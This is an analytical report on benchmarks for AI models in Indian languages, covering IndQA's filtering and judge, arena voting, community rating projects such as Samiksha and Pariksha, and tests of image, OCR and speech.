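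If the questions are spread evenly, each variety has about 190 of them and each combination of variety and domain has about 19. A separate score for food questions in Odia would therefore be very imprecise.

None of IndQA's domains is devoted to health, farming, banking or public services, although Sivaram's article for IBM, *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*, lists health and current affairs among them. The article also suggests that IndQA can help companies evaluate models before deployment. The test's scores on history and literature might be useful to a Marathi newspaper, but a hospital would learn very little from them.

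### Keeping only the questions that models failed

OpenAI tested each draft question on its strongest models at the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that a majority of these models failed to answer acceptably. It did this to leave room for progress, since leading models had already saturated MMMLU.

This kind of filtering lowers every model's score, but it lowers the filtering models' scores most. Suppose experts draft 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and four models are equally good at answering them. A developer uses three of the models as filters and keeps a question only if at least two of the three fail. The fourth model belongs to a rival. Each model's chance of success depends only on whether the question is easy or hard. If each model has a 0.7 chance of failing a hard question, the chance that at least two filtering models fail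 it is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784, so the developer keeps about 392 of the 500 hard questions.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Each model's chance of an acceptable answer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Questions kept | 14 | 392 | 406 |
| Acceptable answers by each filtering model | 4.5 | 73.5 | 78 (19%) |
| Acceptable answers by the rival | 12.6 | 117.6 | 130 (32%) |

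The rival now leads by 13 points, although each of the four models answered 60% of the drafts. The rival's score has also fallen by almost half because the filter removed nearly all the easy questions. A score of 35% on a filtered test therefore doesn't mean that a model fails two-thirds of the questions Indian users ask. OpenAI doesn't say how many drafts it rejected, so outsiders can't estimate what the models would have scored without the filter. Even those scores would be lower than everyday performance, because OpenAI asked the experts for difficult questions.

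The table counts the answers that the filtering models gave during filtering. If they answered the questions again, the size of their disadvantage would depend on why they had failed. A model that lacked the relevant fact would probably fail again, but one that failed by chance might succeed. In this simplified example all the failures are due to chance, so new answers would bring all four models to 32%. With real models, the disadvantage would probably shrink but not disappear.

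Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a related method with 18 models and four English datasets. The method trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, then removes the items the classifiers usually get right. When the researchers tested a model on items filtered with a version of the same model, it typically fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining items in one dataset, although most had scored 80% to 90% on the full version.

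Those models were small by today's standards, and OpenAI's majority rule spreads the disadvantage over several models, so the effect on IndQA may be smaller, though probably in the same direction. OpenAI warns that the filtering could disadvantage all its models and makes GPT-5 hard to compare with others.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering left a larger share of items on which human annotators had disagreed. IndQA could have the same problem. If an expert's criteria are eccentric or wrong, good models will tend to fail the question, and OpenAI will keep it for that reason. OpenAI had other experts review each question, which should have removed some such questions, but it hasn't published how often reviewers disagreed.

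### Scores at launch

Adda247's *IndQA*, an explainer from an Indian exam-preparation company, lists the launch scores. They are secondhand, and all the models are now old.

| Model | Score (%) | Used as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9 | For part of the set |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7 | No |
| Grok 4 | 28.5 | No |
| o3 | 28.1 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1 | No |

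GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to rank the two. If a model's scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average has a standard error of 30/√2,278, or about 0.6 points, which is as large as the lead. The filter also biases the comparison against GPT-5 by an unknown amount.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, but the filter affects those comparisons too. OpenAI used GPT-4o in filtering all the questions but GPT-5 in filtering only some of them, so the 15-point gap between the two models probably exaggerates the improvement. The upward trend is still likely to be real, because GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest even though it wasn't used in the filtering.

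Adda247 also reports that GPT-5 scored about 45% in Hindi and 44% in Hinglish, and that the lowest scores were in Bengali and Telugu. The scores don't support its conclusion that models have gaps in handling "these scripts", because each language has its own questions, and the Bengali experts may have written harder ones or stricter rubrics. For this reason, OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages. The similar Hindi and Hinglish scores are likewise weak evidence that GPT-5 handles both equally well.

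OpenAI could learn more by also asking the questions in the English translations it already has, as Romanou and colleagues did with exam questions.

### Private questions and an unchecked judge

OpenAI appears not to have released the questions, the rubrics or the judge's instructions. This makes IndQA less likely to leak into training data, as IN22 and old exam papers may have done. The questions could still leak, because testing a rival's model through its online service means sending them to the rival.

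Nobody outside OpenAI can check IndQA's rubrics, recalculate its scores or test a new model on it. In Sivaram's article, the IBM engineer Michal Shmueli-Scheuer argues that open benchmarks make progress "measurable, transparent and reproducible". IBM has an interest in open benchmarks because its researchers helped build one, MILU, but the argument is sound. OpenAI could address much of this concern by publishing a sample of questions and letting an independent group test models on the rest.

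OpenAI has not published how often the judge's decisions match its experts'. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which an older GPT-4 judge agreed poorly with people in Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi and Odia, all of which are in IndQA. That judge compared or rated whole answers. Deciding whether an answer mentions a particular custom is easier, and newer models are better at it, so IndQA's judge is probably more accurate.

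Even so, the choice of judge can change rubric scores. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench answers with a different judge, its scores differed by 7 to 27 points from those OpenAI had reported. A shift of that size on IndQA would be larger than most of the gaps between models in the launch table. OpenAI could check its judge against experts by having them grade a few hundred answers in each language. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 42 judges with human raters in eight Indian languages, so such a check is feasible.

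OpenAI also chose the subjects, the filtering models and the judge, and it has a commercial interest in the results because India is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Its staff can study the questions that their models fail, while competitors cannot. This could help OpenAI's models, but the filter works against them, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. A developer's model doesn't always lead its own test, though. A rival's model leads Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how reliably models answer easy questions, with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

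### Whose customs count as correct

The ten experts OpenAI describes include a Telugu actor with over 750 films, a chess grandmaster, an editor of a Kannada dictionary, a Punjabi composer and a professor who studies Odishan temples. They are good people to ask about cinema, chess or temple architecture, but less obviously the right people to ask what families eat on a weekday or how neighbours settle a dispute.

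OpenAI says the experts speak both English and the language they write in at a native level. It cites the roughly one billion Indians whose primary language isn't English as a reason for building IndQA, but people with native-level English are a small and relatively privileged part of India. A landless labourer in Bihar may keep Chhath differently from a professor in Patna, and the rubric will reflect whichever version the expert knows. The experts include a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equality, so the group isn't uniform, but OpenAI doesn't break it down by caste, class, religion or region.

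Customs also vary among speakers of the same language. Hindi speakers in Rajasthan and Bihar may give different answers about wedding food, and both can be right. OpenAI asked experts for questions tied to their own regions, so many questions may name the place they are about. If a question doesn't, a rubric based on one region's custom would penalise an answer that is correct in another region.

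*Common to Whom?* (2026) deals with this directly by studying how everyday customs differ between regions of India. The researchers used GPT-4 and their own examples to draft open-ended questions on 39 topics, such as what gift is most common for new parents, ending with 611 after reviewing them by hand. They excluded questions about government policy and other institutional facts. Their test set, INDICA, has answers from different regions, whereas IndQA has one ideal answer per question. An IndQA rubric could do something similar by giving points for saying that the custom varies, but only if the expert included that criterion.

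### Tests of newer models

No public IndQA scores seem to exist for models released in 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the Indian-language tests that Sarvam, Krutrim and BharatGen report for five of their models. MILU appears twice, but IndQA isn't on the list. Indian developers could hardly report IndQA scores without access to the questions.

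*Inspect India Evals* (2026) is the closest open alternative. It includes 300 open-ended questions, each with four criteria that a model uses to grade the answer. The questions cover constitutional law, history, health, agriculture and state government, so they are closer than IndQA's to what a farmer or a patient might ask. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored highest, at 60%. That score can't be compared with GPT-5's 35% on IndQA, because IndQA has different questions and was filtered to remove those most models could answer.

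The paper attributes Sarvam-M's lead to the model's familiarity with regional traditions and festivals. This is also doubtful, because none of the five subjects is about festivals. Better knowledge of Indian law or farm policy would be a simpler explanation, as would a judge's bias toward the model's style.

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) needs no judge because it asks for short factual answers. Its builders used a language model to write difficult questions about India with answers of one to five words, copied exactly from a source text. On its strictest measure, an answer counts as correct only if it contains the expected words. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62% on the 3,471 questions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B scored about 38%, and Sarvam 30B scored 28%.

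These scores are easier to reproduce than IndQA's, but the matching rule, like BLEU, gives no credit for a correct name in a different spelling. Some of Gemini's 24-point lead over GPT-5.4 Mini may therefore come from how the two models phrase their answers. The format also rules out questions like the one about visiting a friend on kharna, where a useful answer needs several sentences.

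## Ratings by Indian users and communities

An IndQA rubric lists what an expert thinks a good answer needs. Other projects ask users which answers they prefer, or ask groups that work with a community what would suit the people there. Both questions differ from asking whether an answer is correct. In a constructed example, a farmer in Karnataka writes that hail flattened the millet last night and asks whether the government's crop insurance will pay. Farmers must report such damage within 72 hours.

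| Answer | Correct? | Likely to win a vote? | Suitable for the farmer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't worry, the insurer will inspect your field and pay you." | No | Yes | No |
| The scheme's clauses on local disasters, in legal Kannada | Yes | No | No |
| "Photograph the field, then phone the insurer or go to your bank within 72 hours." | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Raters might vote for the reassuring answer even though it could lead the farmer to lose the claim. People who know a community well can also disagree about which answers are suitable. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five Indian health organisations about chatbots. One saw value in reassuring answers that might be slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

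### Indic LLM-Arena

AI4Bharat launched Indic LLM-Arena in November 2025. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site copies the method of LMArena, a global platform with few Indian votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses about 136,000 LMArena votes from 2025, in which the four most common prompt languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

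Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, says existing leaderboards neglect Indian language use, cultural context and safety. The arena accepts code-mixed prompts such as "Wahan Andhra meals milta hai?" ("Do they serve Andhra meals there?") and converts Latin letters into Indian scripts as people type. Sankrityayan (2025), in *We Judged AI Models for Indian Experiences with the all-new Indic LLM-Arena*, found that the transliteration tool struggled with borrowed words, so at launch it hindered the code-mixed prompts the arena was meant to attract.

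To illustrate context, Khan says a good housewarming gift in India would be sweets or an idol of Ganesha, not wine. The idol would suit many Hindu homes but not a Muslim one. Voting handles this variation better than a single ideal answer does, because users can judge an answer by their own customs.

User votes are a poor measure of safety, though. Khan wants models to avoid caste stereotypes and misinformation about religious communities, but a user who asks for a nasty rumour may well vote for the model that supplies one.

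Google Cloud supports the arena, and Google's Gemini models compete in it. Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud & IIT Madras Launch Indic Arena* covers the launch alongside new capacity for running Gemini in India, so Google has a clear commercial interest. NE Herald's *Expanding AI infrastructure in India* reports that Google provides cloud credits and that AI4Bharat runs the site independently. Hiding the models' names also stops voters from favouring a brand, but it doesn't address who chooses the models. Sankrityayan counted ten OpenAI models at launch, five from Google, three from Meta, one from Alibaba and none from Anthropic, DeepSeek or Sarvam.

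AI4Bharat promised to publish a leaderboard once it had enough votes. It doesn't seem to have since published a ranking, the number of votes or the number of languages covered, so it is not known which models lead in any language.

### From votes to ratings

The arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that system A beats system B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Leaderboards usually convert these to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of d points means a winning probability of

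1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 50-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)) = 1 / 1.75, or about 57%. The lower-rated model wins the other 43% of comparisons that have a winner, and most users would hardly notice the difference in a few conversations. A rating also doesn't measure absolute quality, because a useless answer can win against a worse one.

Pooling votes across languages can hide disagreement. Suppose model A wins 60% of 9,000 Hindi votes against model B but only 30% of 1,000 Odia votes. It wins 5,700 of the 10,000 votes overall, a lead of about 50 Elo points, although Odia users prefer B by more than two to one.

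AI4Bharat plans separate rankings for each language, which would solve this problem but require many more votes. If 1,000 Odia votes were spread evenly across the 19 launch models, each model would take part in about 105 comparisons. Its win rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, or nearly 70 rating points, so the ranking could easily miss a true lead of 50 points.

A small number of votes is enough when one model is much better than the others. *IndicTalk* (2026), which describes a collection of Indian-language conversations, used 509 blind votes to choose among three models for summarising text in four languages. That is about 42 votes per pair of models in each language. Sarvam-M won clearly, but the other two models were older and less than a third of its size.

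### Pariksha

For *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers worked with Karya, an Indian company that pays people for language work, to run a more controlled comparison of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Karya workers compared pairs of answers and also scored single answers. Three people judged each item, for a total of about 90,000 human judgements, and GPT-4 judged the same items.

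GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did best in most languages. The human raters agreed only moderately when comparing pairs of answers (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people fairly well when comparing pairs but less well when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. It also ranked its own answers higher than people did.

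The 90,000 judgements covered only 20 questions per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on culture. Extra raters make the scores on those questions more precise, but they can't show how a model would handle other questions.

### Samiksha

Samiksha, a larger project by Microsoft Research India, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, has far more questions. The Collective Intelligence Project is a New York organisation that promotes public involvement in AI governance. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, describe how the team produced the questions:

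1. Researchers interviewed 14 civil society organisations in health, law, finance and education (the breakdown by field adds up to 13). Half of them already ran chatbots.
2. The researchers sorted the topics that came up into eight themes per field, such as maternal health, loans, and property and inheritance.
3. Karya workers wrote questions on these themes in their own languages, choosing things they would really ask an expert or a chatbot.
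4. Language experts rejected questions that were vague, off-topic or like a textbook.

This produced 23,785 questions, with at least 500 for each field in each language. One Punjabi question is about whom to contact when a pension is late. It is similar to the question about a missing PM-KISAN payment, which no exam board sets.

The 11 languages are Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Indian English, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. The 12 scheduled languages left out, including Urdu, Odia and Maithili, have about 130 million first-language speakers.

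The questions are realistic, but people wrote them for a test. In the project's pilot, which covered health in three languages, a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues also found that the workers' questions were less urgent than the questions people ask in practice. They had 260 questions from the logs of a working chatbot but left them out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation.

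#### How people scored the answers

Raters scored single answers from 1 to 3 on four measures:

- **Content:** 3 for no problems, 2 for one and 1 for two or more, such as missing details or irrelevant information
- **Language:** the same scale, for problems such as bad grammar or unclear meaning
- **Trust:** 3 for complete trust, 2 for trust after checking and 1 for wanting an expert to check
- **Local knowledge:** 3 for a complete understanding of the local context, 2 for a partial one and 1 for none

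Bhat and colleagues describe an answer to a Kannada question about how insurance helps farmers after drought, crop loss or the death of livestock. The answer listed the benefits of insurance but included no government scheme, eligibility rules or instructions for claiming. If a rater ticked two content problems (1 point) and no language problems (3), would trust the answer after checking it (2), and saw partial local knowledge (2), the score would be the average, 2.0.

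None of the measures covers factual accuracy. Pilot raters had found accuracy hard to judge, so the team asked about trust instead. This is a sensible limit on what to ask non-experts, but it means the false reassurance about hail damage could score 3 on every measure. The scores are therefore evidence of how suitable and trustworthy answers seem to users, and people other than these raters have to check the answers for accuracy.

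#### Results

The team collected answers from 17 models and dropped three whose output was often unusable. People rated the other 14. In a separate task, raters chose the better of two answers.

| Method | Top model | Rank of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring single answers | Qwen3 235B | Last |
| People comparing two answers | Gemma 3 27B | 2nd |
| Model judges scoring single answers | GPT-5 | 1st |
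| Model judges comparing two answers | GPT-5 | 1st |

Bhat and colleagues call the contrast between GPT-5's last-place and first-place rankings the "GPT-5 paradox" and treat it as a disagreement between people and model judges. But people who compared answers side by side ranked GPT-5 second overall and first in Kannada and Telugu. Much of the contrast therefore comes from asking people in two different ways.

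The scoring form may explain the difference between GPT-5's single scores and its results in side-by-side comparisons. Its answers tended to be long and full of jargon, which gives raters more faults to mark. When raters compare such an answer with a less detailed one, the extra detail may outweigh those faults. Single scores are closer to normal use, because a farmer sees only one answer, but on this form a clumsy word counts as much as an incomprehensible sentence.

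When raters scored answers individually, Qwen averaged 2.68 out of 3 and GPT-5 averaged 2.43, a difference of one point per answer when summed over the four measures. When raters compared answers in pairs, they called both bad in 24% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%, even though individually scored answers averaged 2.57 overall. Some raters may have used "both bad" for any tie.

Results varied more by language than by field. Average scores by field ranged only from 2.58 in health to 2.65 in education and finance. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.73 in Assamese but 0.17 in Kannada. Nine of the 14 models had only about 1,000 single-answer ratings each, or roughly 90 per language. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference of 0.15 between two such models in one language could be due to chance, so the Kannada ranking is weak evidence of which models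 are better.

The written analysis of individual answers may be more useful to developers than the rankings. Some answers to Bengali questions recommended payment services from Bangladesh or cited its labour law. The prompt didn't give the user's country, so Bangladesh was a reasonable guess, but these answers were useless to someone in Kolkata. A Gujarati answer literally translated English phrases such as "stepping stone".

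### Model judges in Indian languages

Four open models also judged the Samiksha answers: Qwen3 235B, Sarvam-M, Kimi K2 and Gemma 3 27B. Their overall ranking of the 14 models tested had a Kendall correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, so the two rankings put about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. With so few models, a correlation this low could easily be due to chance.

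The judge models agreed with one another on 92% of paired comparisons, but shared biases could produce this agreement as easily as accurate judgements could. None of the judges is an OpenAI model, so a bias towards their own answers can't explain why they preferred GPT-5. They may have learned a similar style from text written by OpenAI's models, which could bias them towards GPT-5's answers.

The judges also exaggerated the differences between models. They rated GPT-5 at 2,489 and Aya Expanse 32B, the lowest-rated model, at 946. By the formula above, Aya would beat GPT-5 about once in 7,000 comparisons. People, who also ranked Aya last, still preferred its answers in 28% of its comparisons with other models. Some of this disagreement may come from the judges' instructions to pick a winner even for a slight advantage.

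In the pilot, two model judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human scores. Hamna and colleagues interpret the wider spread of human scores as sensitivity to details the judges missed. Part of the spread is probably noise, which would lower the correlation even for an excellent judge. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, as Watts and colleagues did.

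In the 2025 talk *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram said that model judges consistently overestimate performance and urged particular caution with them in low-resource languages. Results from Samiksha suggest caution is also needed in Hindi, where the model judges ranked GPT-5 first but people scoring single answers ranked it eighth. The same concern applies to the model that OpenAI uses to grade IndQA.

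Bhat and colleagues showed two judges examples of human ratings from the same field and language, using only answers on which both raters had agreed. Sarvam-M's correlation with human ratings rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking. Such examples make judges better at predicting what raters like, but they can also lead judges to repeat the raters' mistakes, such as trusting false claims that sound credible.

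### Who rates the models

Community evaluation probably uses more representative questions. People who worry about late pensions or a doctor's advice wrote Samiksha's questions, while exam boards and academics wrote most of the alternatives. It is less clear that the raters represent Indians in general.

The 15 people who wrote the pilot's questions were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly. Eleven were women, and all but one had an undergraduate education or higher. Twelve were also among the 23 people who rated the answers. The raters could judge whether advice on caring for an elderly parent was clear, but no elderly people wrote questions on the subject.

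Bhat and colleagues give no similar breakdown for the full study. They say Karya focuses on rural and economically disadvantaged people and pays well above the minimum wage. The training also introduced workers to chatbots, which suggests some had little experience with them. These are good signs, but figures on age, education, income and caste would be better evidence.

Pay affects who takes part and how they work. The pilot paid workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation, and paying per item rewards speed. The pilot also required a spoken explanation for each rating, which discouraged careless clicking. Workers found this slow and difficult, so the full study kept it only for local knowledge.

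The arena relies on volunteers, who are likely to have time, internet access and an interest in AI. They ask their own questions, which is an advantage over paid question-writing, but many may just be trying out the site. Sankrityayan, for example, asked what the name Vasu means. With no information about the voters, AI4Bharat couldn't correct for a shortage of older or rural users.

Civil society organisations can fill some gaps. The Samiksha team held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations. One expert from Nagaland, in the northeast, said models kept recommending digital careers, while many young people there hoped to train for beauty and spa work in bigger cities. Health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or home remedies alongside urgent medical care, because frightened patients might use them as a reason to delay treatment. Users might like such answers because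 they offer an alternative to the hospital.

### Tuning to the vote

Khan says AI4Bharat will release all its anonymised data and code. Outsiders could then check the rankings, but developers could also train models on the winning answers. Models trained this way will learn to give confident reassurance if voters reward it.

A developer could also enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 15 points, the highest rating will be about 23 points too high on average, nearly half of a 50-point lead. AI4Bharat could prevent this by publishing every version's rating.

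Sitaram recommends keeping a benchmark private if people will use it for important decisions. Samiksha's researchers mostly chose models with downloadable weights to avoid leaking the questions, but they accessed GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud service. An arena is harder to keep private because every prompt has to reach the competing models. New prompts from users make memorising old answers less useful, but they don't stop a developer from learning what voters prefer.

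### Other Indian evaluations in 2026

Indian developers still publish few results that outsiders can compare. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* covers 12 organisations supported by IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. Only Sarvam reports scores on a broad set of tests. BharatGen reports a few, and the other ten report none in the eight areas studied.

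In August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a platform for evaluating speech systems, language models and document processing. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the platform also covers safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning. The organisers call it independent, although AI4Bharat builds its own models, including IndicTrans2.

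Banerjee and Saha (2026) argue in *Position* that India already has good test sets but lacks a trusted institution to combine their results. The 58 AI practitioners they consulted consistently favoured formal governance and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure would help readers of both AI4Bharat projects see who funds them, which models the organisers helped to build and how they choose which models compete. It wouldn't make the voters more representative. That would require recruiting people who don't already use these sites.

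## Tests with images, documents and speech

Nearly all the tests described so far give a model clean, typed text, but many Indians also use voice or images on their phones. One in five internet users in India used voice commands in 2024, according to Business Standard (2025). Sangani (2026), in *India's internet user base tops 950 million*, reports that 44% of users in 2025 used AI features, a category that includes voice search, image search, chatbots and photo filters.

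A farmer in Bihar might photograph a half-completed crop-loss form and a flattened field, then ask aloud in Bhojpuri what is missing from the form. A text-only test shows at most how a model would answer if someone had first typed all of this out correctly.

| What the system has to do | Gap also found in text tests | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the question | Bhojpuri counted as Hindi | Accent, pauses, background noise |
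| Read the form | Little public-service text | Handwriting, blur, layout |
| Recognise the damage | Few Indian subjects | Local crops and landscapes |

### IndicVisionBench

Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025), in *IndicVisionBench*, describe a test that Krutrim and Ola Electric built and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It covers English and the same ten scheduled languages as IndQA, in three tasks:

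- **Questions about images:** There are about 4,100 images, each with six questions. Volunteers took 615 of the photos, and the team found the rest through Google among openly licensed images. Gemini models drafted the questions and people corrected them.
- **Caption translation:** People translated the English captions of 106 images into the ten languages.
- **Text recognition:** The 876 scanned pages come from Wikisource, a volunteer-run library of public-domain texts.

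The team aimed for about 100 images from each state or territory. This gives small regions good coverage, but it also means that Lakshadweep, with 101 images, affects the average score almost as much as Uttar Pradesh, which has 129 images and about 3,000 times as many people. Heritage, religion and architecture make up 35% of the material, and a model that recognises temples in Odisha may still fail to recognise hail damage to millet.

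The clearest comparison between languages uses the 106 images that have the same questions in all eleven. The table gives average scores out of 10 on the two short-answer questions for five of the eight models. (Chitrarth-1 is Krutrim's own.)

| Model | English | Hindi | Odia | Ten Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.8 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
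| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o also graded the answers, and the Odia scores could be too low if it reads Odia poorly. But it gave Gemini's Odia answers 7.9, so poor grading is unlikely to explain most of the drop in GPT-4o's own score. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini scored 94% in English and 93% to 97% in the Indian languages, so it had no clear gap. These are older models, and the gap may be smaller in current ones.

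Questions with a false assumption were much harder. One example in the team's 2026 *IndicVisionBench* slides pairs a photo of paneer with a question about the ingredients of a chicken dish. Gemini averaged 6.1 on such questions in English and 4.8 in the Indian languages, and no other model reached 3.5 even in English. This weakness matters to someone who photographs the wrong form and asks how to fill it in.

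The long-answer scores are weak evidence that a model understands images, because Gemini still scored 8.2 in Hindi without the image, compared with 9.1 with it. On the first short-answer question, removing the image lowered its Hindi score from 8.3 to 4.8.

### How repetition distorts an average

Researchers often score text recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. Extra words can push the rate far above 100%.

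| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages 1 to 9 | 20 wrong words per page | 5 wrong words per page |
| Page 10 | 20 wrong words | All words right, then one word repeated 4,900 times |
| Mean word error rate | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| Median word error rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Mean normalised distance | 0.20 | 0.14 |

System B's error rate on the last page is 4,900/100 = 49, so its mean is (9 × 0.05 + 49)/10, or about 4.9. By that measure it looks 25 times worse than system A, although it read nine of the ten pages better. The median, by contrast, is unaffected by the ruined page.

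IndicVisionBench mainly uses the normalised distance in the last row. This divides the number of edits by the length of the longer text, so no page can count for more than 1. System B's last page scores 4,900/5,000 = 0.98. (The paper calls the measure a similarity, but lower is better.)

Faraz and colleagues chose normalised distance between words because of results like Llama 4's in Malayalam, where the mean word error rate was 25.26 but the median was 0.87. They attribute the difference to rare pages on which the model repeated text until it reached its output limit. Across all languages, only 68 of its 876 pages had an error rate above 1. Llama 4 came third in Malayalam on normalised distance.

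Repetition may not fully explain the high word error rates in Malayalam. Long runs of extra text should also raise the character error rate, but Llama 4's mean character error rate in Malayalam was 0.48, close to its median of 0.45. Gemini's word-level distance was 60 out of 100 in Malayalam, compared with 8 in Marathi. Its mean word error rate in Malayalam was 2.26, yet none of its pages there had a character error rate above 1. That could happen if a few reference texts lacked spaces, so that the software counted a whole line as one word. Someone should check the Malayalam pages before concluding that models read the script badly.

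*Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) reports a clearer case of repetition, in Hindi. Singh turned 100 FLORES sentences into images and blurred them. DeepSeek-OCR, a specialised text-recognition model, got stuck repeating itself on two of them, and one output was nearly 72 times the correct length. The model's mean character error rate was 74%, but its median was 1.5%. Singh recommends reporting the median together with the share of outputs that have an error rate above 50%. These figures are more useful than a single average because they show an office how many pages staff will have to redo.

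*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the error on each page at 100%. Its benchmark has 13 tasks but only five languages, all European.

### Books, forms and handwriting

Clean images of typed text barely separate the systems, so they are of little use for choosing one. On Singh's unblurred FLORES images, all ten systems had chrF++ scores between 91 and 98. On 300 scans of real print, the scores ranged from 10 to 86. GPT-5.5 fell from 96.5 to 58.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only to 86.3. The scans are words and short phrases from old Sanskrit books, so the drop also reflects a different language and much shorter text.

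IndicVisionBench uses real scans, but most are printed book pages. Wikisource publishes the correct text alongside each scan, so a model may reproduce a passage from memory instead of reading it. For *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India*, Faraz, Kolla and colleagues (2026) trained a Krutrim model on 1.1 million book pages. On the benchmark, it beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in Telugu and came close in most other languages. It had trouble with forms and index pages, but a test made mostly of book pages would hardly reveal this.

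The same team built a model that extracts names, dates and other fields from nine kinds of Indian government document, such as identity cards and driving licences. It got 89.8% of the fields exactly right. That test is closer to office work, but it is private and the documents are in English.

*BaFCo* (2026) tests models on multi-page government forms in Bengali, for which no comparable benchmark existed. Gemini 3 Pro was best at extracting information from the Bengali forms, while GPT-5.2 was best on English forms from the same fields.

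Handwriting is still difficult for software to read. *Handwritten Text Recognition for Low Resource Languages* (Dey, 2025) reports a system that recognised 81% of characters in a set of handwritten Hindi paragraphs and 92% to 96% in three Urdu sets. The sets differ too much to compare the two languages. At 81%, a ten-letter name would contain about two errors. Several of the handwriting datasets listed in *BhashaSutra* cover only single words or characters, so they are poor substitutes for completed forms as test material.

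### BharatBench

*BharatBench* (Krutrim AI Team, 2025) combines text, image and speech tests in eight Indian languages, with some parts in English or other languages too. The new material includes:

- 300 text examples for five tasks, such as questions about Indian culture and grammar correction
- 30 newspaper images per language, each with five prompts
- about 40 scanned pages, mostly in Hindi
- speech recordings from 50 people

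The rest is four English image tests that Krutrim translated with IndicTrans2. One of them, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. Translating these tests, like translating exams, doesn't add Indian subjects.

Krutrim's *Introducing BharatBench* says models trained for Indian languages tend to do much better than generic ones, but its own tables show mixed results. On the cultural questions, Krutrim-2 beat GPT-4o in one of nine languages, tied in five and lost in three. Krutrim's image model, Chitrarth, beat Llama 3.2 11B on POPE in Telugu by 71 to 55, but Llama won in Hindi on all three translated tests with published scores. For the newspaper images, Krutrim published scores only for captions.

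Krutrim's speech system had a word error rate of 13% in Hindi, compared with 19% for a commercial baseline. The test had 50 speakers across eight languages, or about six per language, which is too few to show how well the system handles different accents.

### Reading aloud and talking

FLEURS, the usual multilingual speech test, takes its sentences from FLORES. Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) asked three native speakers to read each sentence aloud, and other workers rejected recordings that didn't match the text. A Hindi speaker would therefore read the airport sentence as the translator wrote it. Someone telling a friend about the accident might instead say *airport pe, matlab, fire brigade ki gadi palat gai* ("at the airport, I mean, a fire engine overturned"), with a filler word and English nouns. A reading task also excludes people who can't read, who may depend on voice the most.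 Four of the eight Indian speech tests in *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) consist largely of read speech.

#### Voice of India

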